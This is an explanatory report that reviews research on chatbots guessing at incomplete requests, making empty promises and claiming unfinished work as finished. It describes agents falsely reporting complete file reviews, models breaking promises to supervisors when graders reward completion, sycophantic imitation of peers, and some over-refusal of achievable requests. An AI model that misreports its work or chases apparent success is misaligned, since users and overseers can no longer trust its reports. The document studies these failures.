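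The Model Spec treats a comforting manner and an unfounded claim differently. Infobae reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed instructions on style because the manner of an answer should suit each user. The model should still approach questions objectively. It can take a particular point of view if a user explicitly asks, but not merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it. An earlier update, in August 2026, clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Under these rules, a chatbot may be warm about the Friday deadline but may not promise a report it cannot produce.

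*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in its current form in January 2026, tells Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that users expect without stating them, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The constitution also rules out white lies, but leaves a good deal of room for kindness. In its example, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not claim that nothing could have been done, but it can comfort the owner by pointing out that hindsight gives a clarity they didn't have at the time.

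Anthropic says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the ideals in its constitution, and OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. These documents therefore show what the companies want, but not how often a chatbot states its assumptions.

### Whether the user can see the guess

The defence works well for the landlord's email, because the user can tell by reading it whether the tone is right and can have it changed in seconds. It works badly for the package in *The Polite Liar*. A delivery estimate looks the same whether it comes from a tracking system or from an average, so the user has nothing to correct until the package fails to arrive.

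Some products make guesses easier to see. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan before it answers, and the user can redirect it while it works. This makes the exchange more like a conversation, where a listener's frown can stop a speaker in mid-sentence. It helps only if the plan includes the doubtful assumption. A plan to "proofread the report, then check the layout" would not reveal that the model had picked the wrong report.

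Other changes could have the opposite effect. In the same week, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats that interrupt a conversation. Many caveats are worth removing, but "I take it you mean the quarterly report" also interrupts a conversation, and training that discourages caveats in general could discourage it too. The release notes don't indicate whether this happened.

If chatbots fill gaps in order to cooperate, we also have to explain why they don't flag guesses that a cooperative speaker would. Grice's speaker said "somewhere in the South of France" because he didn't know the town. The open models that Sadi and colleagues tested rarely signalled that they lacked information when they answered incomplete questions. A habit learned from human conversation could explain why those models guessed, but a good conversation partner would have told the user more often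 that the answer was a guess.

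## What models do when a request leaves something out

A request can look complete when it isn't. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market records and asked each one, among other things, how trading volume had changed. "Volume" can mean the number of shares traded or the amount of money paid for them. Agents that measured money typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%.

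Both findings can be right. The records covered a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and the fund's price rose a great deal over the period they covered, 2015 to 2024. If the number of shares traded falls by 4.6% in a year while the price rises by 11%, the money changing hands rises by about 6%.

The agents, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, worked on their own, so each had to decide what the question meant. That choice accounted for 95% of the variation in their answers, so very little of the disagreement came from their calculations. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that had chosen the same measure it spanned no more than 0.25.

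Asking the same model again would not always have revealed the problem. When Gao and Xiao repeated the test with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who checked a Codex result by running Codex again would almost always have got the same result, and might have taken this to mean that the question had only one answer.

Other agents' opinions didn't settle the matter either. After reading written reviews of their work, 41% of the Claude agents moved towards the middle estimate for volume and 40% moved away from it. When they saw the five top-rated reports, 87% of those that had measured volume in money switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to money. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, probably a form of sycophancy. Review could not have identified the right measure, because that depends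 on why someone wants to know.

The harm to a reader depends on how an agent words its result. If the agent measured dollar volume but writes that "trading volume rose 6.1% a year," the reader can't tell which meaning it chose. Writing "dollar volume rose 6.1% a year" would make the choice clear.

### Questions with the subject removed

An expert could overlook the two meanings of "volume", but "Of which tribe was this chief?" is plainly incomplete because it doesn't name the chief. When Sadi and colleagues removed the subject from questions in this way, the five models' error rate on the questions they attempted rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The results look different as shares of all the questions, including those the models didn't answer.

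| Outcome | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, refusal or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The models gave far fewer correct answers and asked questions or declined to answer far more often. Wrong answers per question fell slightly, but they made up a larger share of the answers the models did give, so a user who receives an answer has more reason to doubt it.

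The fairest comparison uses the 469 cases in which a model answered both the complete and incomplete forms of a question. The model was right only on the complete form in 97 of them and only on the incomplete form in 20. Based on the published counts, the error rate in these cases rose from about 36% to 52% when the question was incomplete, a somewhat larger increase than in the headline figures.

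The same counts imply that the models tended to ask for clarification or decline to answer when the question was harder. They had answered about 46% of the complete versions of those questions incorrectly. They may therefore have asked partly because they had no likely answer, and not only because they detected that the subject was missing.

All five models asked or declined at similar rates, from 31.7% to 35.9%, but their guesses differed in quality. Gemma 3's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

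Across both forms of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedges appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones, but the difference was too small to be much use. A user comparing one wrong answer with one right answer by wording alone would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Judging by the published hedging rates, a user who trusted only unhedged answers to the incomplete questions would still have been misled nearly half the time.

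The 27 answers that stated an assumption or mentioned the gap gave users a better warning. The search for these answers matched particular strings of text, so it may have missed a few with unusual wording.

Sadi and colleagues marked the answers against the key for the original question, which probably makes the guesses look false more often than they were. A model that took "this chief" to mean Sitting Bull and answered "Lakota" would have been right about Sitting Bull but marked wrong, because the key gave Geronimo's tribe. The 52.0% therefore measures how often a model failed to give the answer the questioner had in mind, which matters to the questioner but isn't the same as stating a falsehood.

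The questions were also artificial. People rarely ask about "this chief" unless they have already mentioned one, and some questions lost more information than others. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, but errors rose by a similar amount when those questions were excluded, from 34.1% to 48.8%.

The rate of asking depends almost entirely on a later audit that corrected the raters' labels. Of the 239 replies to incomplete questions that count as asking or declining, 238 got that label in the audit, and the other was empty. The audit followed the study's own rules, and the researchers published every changed label, so the rate is probably sound. But an AI system helped with the audit, and people who disagree with the audit's decisions could arrive at a different rate.

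### Vague questions and false answers

Much larger collections of questions show the same association between vagueness and error. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 queries from 13 sets of test questions. They had a model label each query for 17 features of its wording, such as negation, rare words and lack of specificity. GPT-4o then answered six rewordings of each query. They classed a query as "safe" if none of the answers seemed to be a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more.

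Lack of specificity was the feature most strongly associated with higher risk. Vague queries had 2.38 times the odds of falling into a higher risk category than specific ones did. For example, if 20% of specific queries were risky, about 37% of vague ones would be. Rare words, which often confuse people, made little difference. Queries with a clear, retrievable answer carried much lower risk.

These results cannot show that vagueness causes the errors, because vague questions may be harder in other ways. The association remained when Watson and colleagues left out any one set of questions, so no single set explains it. However, an answer that fit another reading of a vague question could count as a hallucination, as it could in the test with the missing chief. Sadi and colleagues used far fewer questions but asked the same ones with and without the missing detail, so the two studies complement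 each other.

Researchers can also add information instead of removing it. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on questions from patients carrying out their own care, such as which side of a non-stick dressing should face the wound. Giving the models medical and procedural background reduced the share of answers with an error in all seven, but every model still made some errors. Some of the missing information was visual. In one exchange, a patient was trying to identify a packet that the voice-only assistant could not see.

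*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from two health tasks. Some wrong answers may arise because the question leaves out facts about the patient that would determine which of several reasonable answers applies, in which case even a model with more medical knowledge would have to guess.

### Gaps that only an expert would notice

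People with legal problems often don't know which facts matter, so they can't tell what they have left out. *LexPilot* (2026) examined how three advanced models handled such incomplete consultations from laypeople about Chinese civil cases. The models told users explicitly in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases that essential details were missing. They predicted the verdict outright in 34.4% to 41.3% of cases, and in another 19.7% to 32.0% they gave generic advice without discussing how the missing details might change it.

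These rates of acknowledging a gap are far below the 33.7% for trivia, although a wrong guess about a lawsuit can do much more harm. The studies used different models and counted slightly different things, so the size of the difference means little. But the lower rates go against the idea that models fill gaps as a cooperative listener would, since that listener would be more careful when a mistake could do more harm. A model's response may depend more on whether the gap is visible in the wording than on what is at stake.

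*InsufficiencyBench* tests whether models can find legally important gaps in questions. Practising lawyers annotated 202 questions covering six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. Of these, 58 were base questions and 144 were versions with something legally important missing. Ten frontier models found a median of 44% of the missing elements. None scored above 0.46 on F2, a measure from 0 to 1 that also penalizes false alarms but gives more weight to finding what is missing.

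Some models hedged whether or not the request was complete, while others invented the missing fact and answered as if the user had supplied it. No model both qualified its answers to incomplete requests and answered complete ones directly. When every answer carries a warning, users can't tell which ones depend on a guess.

A longer conversation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *DLawBench* (2026), models interview a client over several turns, and the test separates what the client believes from what the court record shows. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.562 on Resolution, which *DLawBench* interprets as evidence that legal knowledge and fluent writing aren't enough to reconstruct the facts. Models did worse with the clients who most needed guidance, so a test with only cooperative, well-informed clients would overestimate the models' performance.

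Some models also filled in what a request left out with the client's one-sided account or legal misunderstanding, based their analysis on it, and presented the result as a professional conclusion. The rater explanation predicts this behaviour, because the client has made clear which answer they would welcome. A model could also do it because the client's account is the only information it has.

Medicine has some evidence from people as well as simulations. In a randomised experiment published in *Nature Medicine*, participants played patients with assigned symptoms and some background on health and lifestyle. They either consulted one of three chatbots or used whatever they would normally use at home, as StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) explains. The researchers had chosen chatbots that recognised the condition in nearly every case when given the information directly.

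According to *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, a news report on the experiment, the models working alone identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases, but consultations with participants identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. Participants didn't know what information the chatbots needed, and a chatbot sometimes offered several diagnoses and left the participant to choose. Missing information and other difficulties in the conversation therefore both contributed to the drop. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* adds that subtle changes in a description could change the response dramatically, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

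If a patient's account were incomplete, a doctor would ask about what was missing. In research by Lange and colleagues, one model, before any intervention, responded with an appropriate clarifying question less than 8% of the time (reported in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

### Working out what the user wants

Most of these tests remove a fact to check whether the model detects the gap. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues at Stanford (2026) let models recover the missing information through conversation. They started from complete tasks in shopping, professional work and coding, such as buying a particular toy excavator for children aged three and over. Another model then played the user, who in that example began with "I need something to keep him busy" and revealed more as the assistant asked questions.

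The assistant could talk to this user for up to 15 turns and had to decide when to start the task. After each turn, the researchers had the assistant rank 15 possible tasks, one of which was correct, in a separate conversation. The score was the share of conversations in which the assistant ranked the correct task first when it decided to start. Random guessing would score about 7%.

| Model | Shopping | Professional work | Coding |
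|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.6% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.9% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.9% | 27.4% | 29.3% |
| Average of 14 models | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |

Models that could do a task did not always find out which task the user meant. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when the shopping tasks were fully specified, but with vague users, the best model identified the right product nearly seven times as often as the worst.

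Each model also tended to start work after about the same number of turns whatever the subject. GPT-5.4 started after one or two turns on average, the Claude and Gemini models after four to six, and the small Qwen3.5-9B after six to nine. This consistency looks more like a general tendency than a response to each gap, which might vary more between shopping and coding.

Longer conversations did not guarantee better results. Qwen3.5-9B's conversations were several times as long as GPT-5.4's, but it found the right product only 15.8% of the time, slightly more than GPT-5.4's 12.9%. Even a friendly clarifying question can waste the user's time if it doesn't help distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

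Dai and colleagues then recruited 50 people to take the assistant's place in shopping conversations, and these people identified the right product 48% of the time. On the same test, the typical model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the averages of 22% to 32% in the table, because this test used only five products and a user who began with a more detailed request.

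The lead over the typical model is fairly convincing, but the lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance because there were so few conversations. The results also varied widely by product. People found the right antacid two-thirds of the time, while 12 of the 14 models found it in fewer than one in six attempts. For dog treats, most models were right nearly every time, compared with two-thirds of the time for people.

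In the most informative part of the experiment, the models guessed the product from the human assistants' conversations. The typical model's score rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 models did better than the human assistants. The models could work out what the user wanted once someone else had asked the questions, but on their own they lacked the information that better questions would have brought out.

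The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better with more reasoning. The use of simulated users is a smaller concern, because when real people took the user's part with three of the models, the assistants found the right product 40.9% of the time, compared with 42.0% with simulated users. But those people described tasks they had already completed, so the comparison is weak evidence about users who don't yet know what they want.

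### Noticing a gap without asking about it

A model might answer an incomplete question because it fails to detect the gap, or it might detect the gap and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these cases using 1,000 questions from an existing test set, 575 of which had more than one reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. Su and Cardie first had ten models answer the questions, then separately had the models classify each question as ambiguous or not.

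The table shows results for five of the models, tested without background passages. The figures for questions the models called ambiguous come from the judging test, and those for clarifying questions come from ordinary answers.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
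| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

The ten models asked for clarification on between 0.2% and 4.9% of ambiguous questions, depending on the model. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but do not tell the user.

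The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than this suggests, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would get all 575 ambiguous ones right without understanding any of them. Averaging each model's accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions corrects for this. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 score about 62%, GPT-4o about 59%, and the weakest of the ten models about 51%. Guessing would score 50%.

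Even so, the models asked for clarification much less often than their judgments would suggest. GPT-4.1 called ambiguous questions ambiguous 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. But it asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more often, but at about the same rate for ambiguous and clear questions, so its requests don't show that it had detected the ambiguity.

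When models were given relevant Wikipedia passages, they answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. A passage about one film version of *Annie* may make a question about the film look answerable without showing which version the user meant.

The test gave the models some reason not to ask. Su and Cardie had prompted them to answer directly, and answering the most likely reading of a trivia question can be sensible. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may be better at noticing missing information.

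One newer result suggests that models do notice when something is missing, at least when a test gives them a way to say so. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a hundred medical exam questions, and it answered 92 correctly. Two further versions of the test removed either the correct option or information needed to answer, and added an option saying that no answer was correct or that there was not enough information. Opus 4.8 chose the added option 82 times in one version and 80 times in the other. Its other 18 and 20 answers were confident and wrong.

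This rate of acknowledging a gap is much higher than in any test where the model had to raise the problem itself. But the added option and the instruction to choose it where appropriate hinted that something might be missing, and a user who types an incomplete question gives no such hint.

Incentives seem to explain these results better than inability does. If models could not detect gaps, giving them an approved way to report gaps should help little, and GPT-4.1 should judge ambiguous and clear questions alike. An incentive to answer would explain why both predictions failed, since a model that gets no credit for asking will tend not to mention a gap until someone asks about it. Inability is still part of the explanation, especially in law, where models found fewer than half of the missing elements, and in shopping, where some asked many questions but learned little.

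None of these studies tested whether training caused the behaviour. Dai and colleagues trained a small model to identify users' tasks better, which shows that training can change the habit but not how it arose. Accuracy scoring could produce a model that recognises a gap when prompted and otherwise answers straight away. So could raters who prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, or fine-tuning examples in which the assistant never asks one. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to train copies of the same model and vary one factor at a time: whether asking earned credit, whether raters saw the whole conversation, or whether the examples included clarifying questions.

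## Why chatbots promise what they cannot do and report what they did not do

A TechRadar editor wanted to make a spreadsheet from nine photographs of printed tables. The tables had about 250 entries on Britain's early black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. According to TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, ChatGPT offered to transcribe them in stages and said its next message would contain a download link. An hour later there was no link, and when the editor asked how much longer it needed, ChatGPT said two to three hours. The next day there was still no spreadsheet. ChatGPT then explained that it could work only while producing a reply, but it also falsely said that the editor's question had "paused the build", when no build was running.

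PC Gamer's *I have been fooled* describes a Reddit user who waited 16 days for a 700-page illustrated children's book and then asked a forum how to download the 487 MB file, which didn't exist. PC Gamer's reporter tried something similar with *Moby-Dick*. ChatGPT produced one sample page, then said that its PDF tools were temporarily unavailable and suggested working out more details in the meantime. OpenAI's *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features* explains that ChatGPT cannot see how its systems are running, so statements like this aren't based on a real check.

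In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, Andrew complained that GPT-4o kept promising to return with finished code. Another user got results by asking "How's it going?", probably because any new message gives the model another chance to do the work. A third tried this for two days and received only more promises. These anecdotes show that the problem is real, but not how common it is.

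A chatbot can sometimes keep the same promise. ChatGPT already had a scheduling tool in January 2025, when the programmer Willison (2025) tried it and received his reminder by email. TechRadar's claim that ChatGPT cannot work in the background outside its agent mode is therefore too broad.

### What makes a promise empty

Tang and colleagues give three reasons why a chatbot's promise can be empty from the start. The chatbot may have no tool for the action ("I'll email you the summary"), it may not be running at the right time ("I'll remind you tomorrow"), or it may have no way to pass the job to the person who would have to do it ("A colleague will call you back"). The reply and a list of the chatbot's tools are enough to reveal the problem right away.

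A chatbot with a scheduler can keep a promise to remind the user only if the model calls the scheduler before its reply ends. Without that call, the chatbot breaks a promise it could have kept. In a false action claim, the chatbot says it has already done something it hasn't, such as writing "Reminder set" when no tool call set one.

A chatbot can keep the promise "Once you send the file, I'll review it", because the user's next message will start the model again. The chatbot in the invented exchange could have made a similar promise by answering, "Send me the report and I'll polish it."

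An empty promise also differs from a broken one, which the chatbot could have kept. Kwan Soo Shin's single-author preprint is about broken promises, where agents accept an instruction and then ignore it. Its claims are too sweeping for this report to rely on them much.

### How often models make them

Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They tested each request in five setups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock and a document search, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to hand work to human staff.

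Four small open-weight models answered every request. With no tools and no information about the setup, they made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and claimed an action that had not happened in 8.7%, for an overall failure rate of 45.9%. The rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. The overall failure rate was 32.8% with basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with access to staff and 14.8% with a scheduler.

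The failure rate varied widely with the kind of request. With no tools, the models failed in 82% of replies when asked to remember something for next time, but in only 28% when asked for a reminder and 19% when asked to watch for an event. A wish to please the user does not obviously explain this pattern, because a promised reminder is as welcome as a promised memory. The models may have learned a standard answer about being unable to set alarms, but no equally familiar answer about memory. Imitation of human conversation could also explain part of the difference, since a person would normally say "I'll remember that."

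GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, failed in only 4.4% of replies with no tools and made no false action claims in any setup. It usually said it couldn't do what the user asked, or explained how the user could do it. When it had a scheduler, it often asked for a missing detail, such as the time, before setting anything.

This result is less certain than the figures for the small models because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own, and the researchers checked its judgments against human labels only for the small models. If the low rate is roughly right, it suggests that ignorance of the setup does not fully explain empty promises. GPT-6.1 Sol had no more information about its setup than the small models did, but it could still avoid most empty promises by not assuming that it would be running tomorrow.

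Every request in the test asked for something to happen later, so the 45.9% is also not an estimate of how often ordinary users receive empty promises. Tang and colleagues searched 49,368 replies from 2023 and 2024 by versions of ChatGPT's models that had no tools. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies. People at that time rarely asked a chatbot to do anything later. The rate may be higher now that companies advertise assistants that remind, monitor and follow up.

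### What changes when the model knows its setup

If models make empty promises because nobody has told them what they can do, then telling them should help. Tang and colleagues tested this by adding a short paragraph of facts about the model's abilities. In the setup without tools, they told the model that it ran only when the user wrote, could not remember past conversations and could not contact anyone.

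They also tried an instruction card that added rules to these facts. The model was not to promise a later action unless it had already made the necessary tool call, and was to say plainly when it couldn't help. A third method left the instructions unchanged and ran an automatic checker on each finished reply. If the checker found a failure, the same model rewrote the reply to remove the promise or false claim.

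An honest refusal is a poor result when the chatbot could have done the task, so Tang and colleagues also measured over-refusal, the share of achievable requests that the model declined. The table gives the results for the four small models. The figures for the card and the rewriting are calculated from the published changes.

| Method | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
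|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the setup | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts about the setup | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Instruction card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Rewriting flagged replies | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Missing information evidently explains some of the empty promises, because giving the models the facts alone removed nearly half of the failures in the setup without tools. But even after reading that they could not act between messages, the models still failed in a quarter of replies, and in 56% of replies to requests to remember something. The instruction card reduced failures much further, so the models could avoid most of these promises once they had a rule to follow. They seem to have lacked both the facts and the habit of checking their promises against them.

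The facts did not reduce failures when the models had a scheduler. Some of those failures came from requests that a scheduler cannot serve, such as remembering an allergy. In others, the model promised to send a reminder but never called the scheduler. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed a call, excluding replies that mainly asked for a detail.

The drawback of the card was that models declined reminders they could have set. Rewriting looks better in the table, but it only replaces "I'll remind you at nine" with an admission that no reminder exists, which is more honest but doesn't give the user a reminder. The same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, so if it cannot detect a kind of failure, it would miss that failure at both steps.

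The models that promised least were not always the most useful. Llama 3.1 8B failed in about half of its replies without tools, but when given a scheduler, it made a tool call in 77.1% of its replies and wrongly refused only 0.5% of achievable requests. The other three models each made a call in less than half of their replies. Gemma 4 12B made no promises without the necessary call, except in replies that asked for details, but it refused 9.3% of achievable requests.

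All these figures depend on the checker. Two people labelled 300 replies without seeing its labels, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly on the outcomes. The checker caught 92% of the failures they identified, but they judged only 69% of the replies it flagged to be failures. When it flagged a reply wrongly, it had typically misclassified an honest refusal or a question as a promise.

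Tang and colleagues therefore calculated a lower limit on the failure rate. If all such disagreements were false alarms, and the checker had missed nothing, the small models would still have failed in 31.5% of replies without tools, and the best of the four in 24.3%. They argue that the checker's mistakes affect the measured failure rates but not the comparisons between methods. That is right if the mistakes are equally common under each method. But refusals became more common after the models received the facts, so false alarms may have too. If so, the table understates how much the facts helped.

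### Reporting unfinished work as finished

A model that makes an empty promise may lack information about what will happen after its reply. But when a model reports on work it has already done, its context (the text available to it) normally contains a record of the files it opened and the commands it ran. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares such records with agents' final reports. It defines *overclaiming* as reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do.

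They gave agents five review tasks of 100 to 519 files each. Three tasks covered code for payment or billing services and the systems that run them, one covered 240 mathematical proofs, and one covered a software team's backlog of work. Each user prompt also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents.

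A file counted as opened if the agent, or any subagent (another copy of a model that it had assigned part of the work), received even one line found nowhere else in the collection. Even by this generous test, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, agents falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't disclose the gap in their report. In total, agents misled the user in 80.4% of incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs.

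The table shows what each model did. The last three columns are percentages of its incomplete reviews.

| Model | Reviews with unopened files | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
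| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Gemini's figures come from 40 runs because it refused the three code tasks, while the other models' figures come from 100 runs each. The models misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually did not mention the gap. Every Claude Opus 5 report either admitted the gap or contained a false claim.

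In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. After a code review, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent had not read 85 of the modules. Users could easily think it had read them all. Claude Opus 5 reported its incomplete work properly. It read 74 of the proofs line by line and told the user that 113 unread ones were the main gap in its report.

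Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, such as a disabled fraud alarm and a backup that reported success while failing. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it opened every file. Agents almost never reported a defect unless they had seen all the evidence for it, and those that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, so the false claim did not cause the difference. But an admission gives the user a reason to look further.

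The researchers chose large collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates describe demanding reviews and not agents' work in general. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each incomplete report contained a false claim, an omission or an admission. When it judged each report eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that people would agree with it. The omissions are weaker evidence than the false claims, because an agent may have good reason to search a collection instead of opening every file.

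### Reward for looking finished, or losing track of the work

An agent that opened one proof reported reading 240, which ignorance of its setup cannot explain. One possible explanation is that training rewards work that looks finished. Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, calls such behavior "apparent-success-seeking". Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped before finishing large, loosely specified tasks and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, where failure would have been obvious, and to list at length what it had done.

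When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. So the model had this information but did not use it when writing the report. Similarly, models often recognise that a question is ambiguous only when someone asks about the ambiguity. Greenblatt doubts that the model was deliberately lying and instead suspects a collection of habits that training had rewarded. He warns that his experience isn't typical because he uses models for unusually hard tasks.

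*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that reward can matter more to a model than honesty. The researchers worked with unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained copies of the same version on invented documents about what the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work, would reward. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, while others described the reverse.

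The model then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so this model's honesty came to depend much more on how the documents described the grader during reinforcement learning.

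This is a stronger test than reading a model's stated reasons, because Højmark and colleagues changed the belief and measured the effect. But the o3 versions had received no safety training, and the test involved a promise that the model could have kept. The result shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that is dishonest to get reward, but not that this is why released models overclaim.

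Smyth and colleagues also cite evidence from OpenAI, which blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Either the training didn't carry over from impossible tasks to tedious ones, or other parts of training more strongly rewarded appearing finished.

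A false report can also come from training that never rewarded lying. Suppose the training tasks were so short that a model always did the work it reported. Writing "I checked all the files" would then have been true every time, and nothing in training would have distinguished checking the files from saying so. The difference would appear only on a longer task, where the model might say it had checked all the files when it had not. Smyth and colleagues discuss both this possibility and rewards for false reports, but their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

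The main alternative to both explanations is that agents lose track of long work. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 stop near the end of its context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. The problem was less severe in Opus 4.6, which has a much larger window, but it began well before that window was full. An agent that has opened 230 of 240 files through hundreds of commands might well miscount.

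However, miscounting is a poor explanation for the worst cases in the review tasks. The files for each task fitted within every commercial model's context window. If agents losing track of what they had read were the main cause, false claims should be concentrated among the nearly complete reviews, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

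Subagents could also explain false claims of completeness, since the main agent sees only what they report back. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models in a further 1,200 runs, forbidding subagents in half and requiring them in the other half. When subagents were forbidden, one agent did all the reading and still falsely claimed completeness in 60.5% of incomplete reviews, so missing records from subagents cannot be the main reason.

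Requiring subagents helped users overall. It cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and the share of all runs that misled the user from 46% to about 31%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The agents in these reviews usually missed only a few files, so poor tracking is a more plausible cause here.

Some false reports may instead describe what the agent expected to find. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The model had been given the step, so a missing file wasn't the problem. It may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced the usual version. Similarly, an agent may claim full coverage at the end of a review because such reports usually do.

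The evidence suggests that models make the most blatant false claims more because they were rewarded for apparent success than because they track their actions poorly, although nobody has shown this directly for the models that Smyth and colleagues tested. The two explanations overlap, since a model that isn't rewarded for accurate reports is less likely to learn to check its record before writing one. To help separate them, researchers could wait until an agent is about to write its report and then give it an accurate list of the files it has opened, much as Tang and colleagues gave chatbots facts about their setup. Poor tracking would be the better explanation if false claims then largely disappeared, and reward would be the better one if they persisted.

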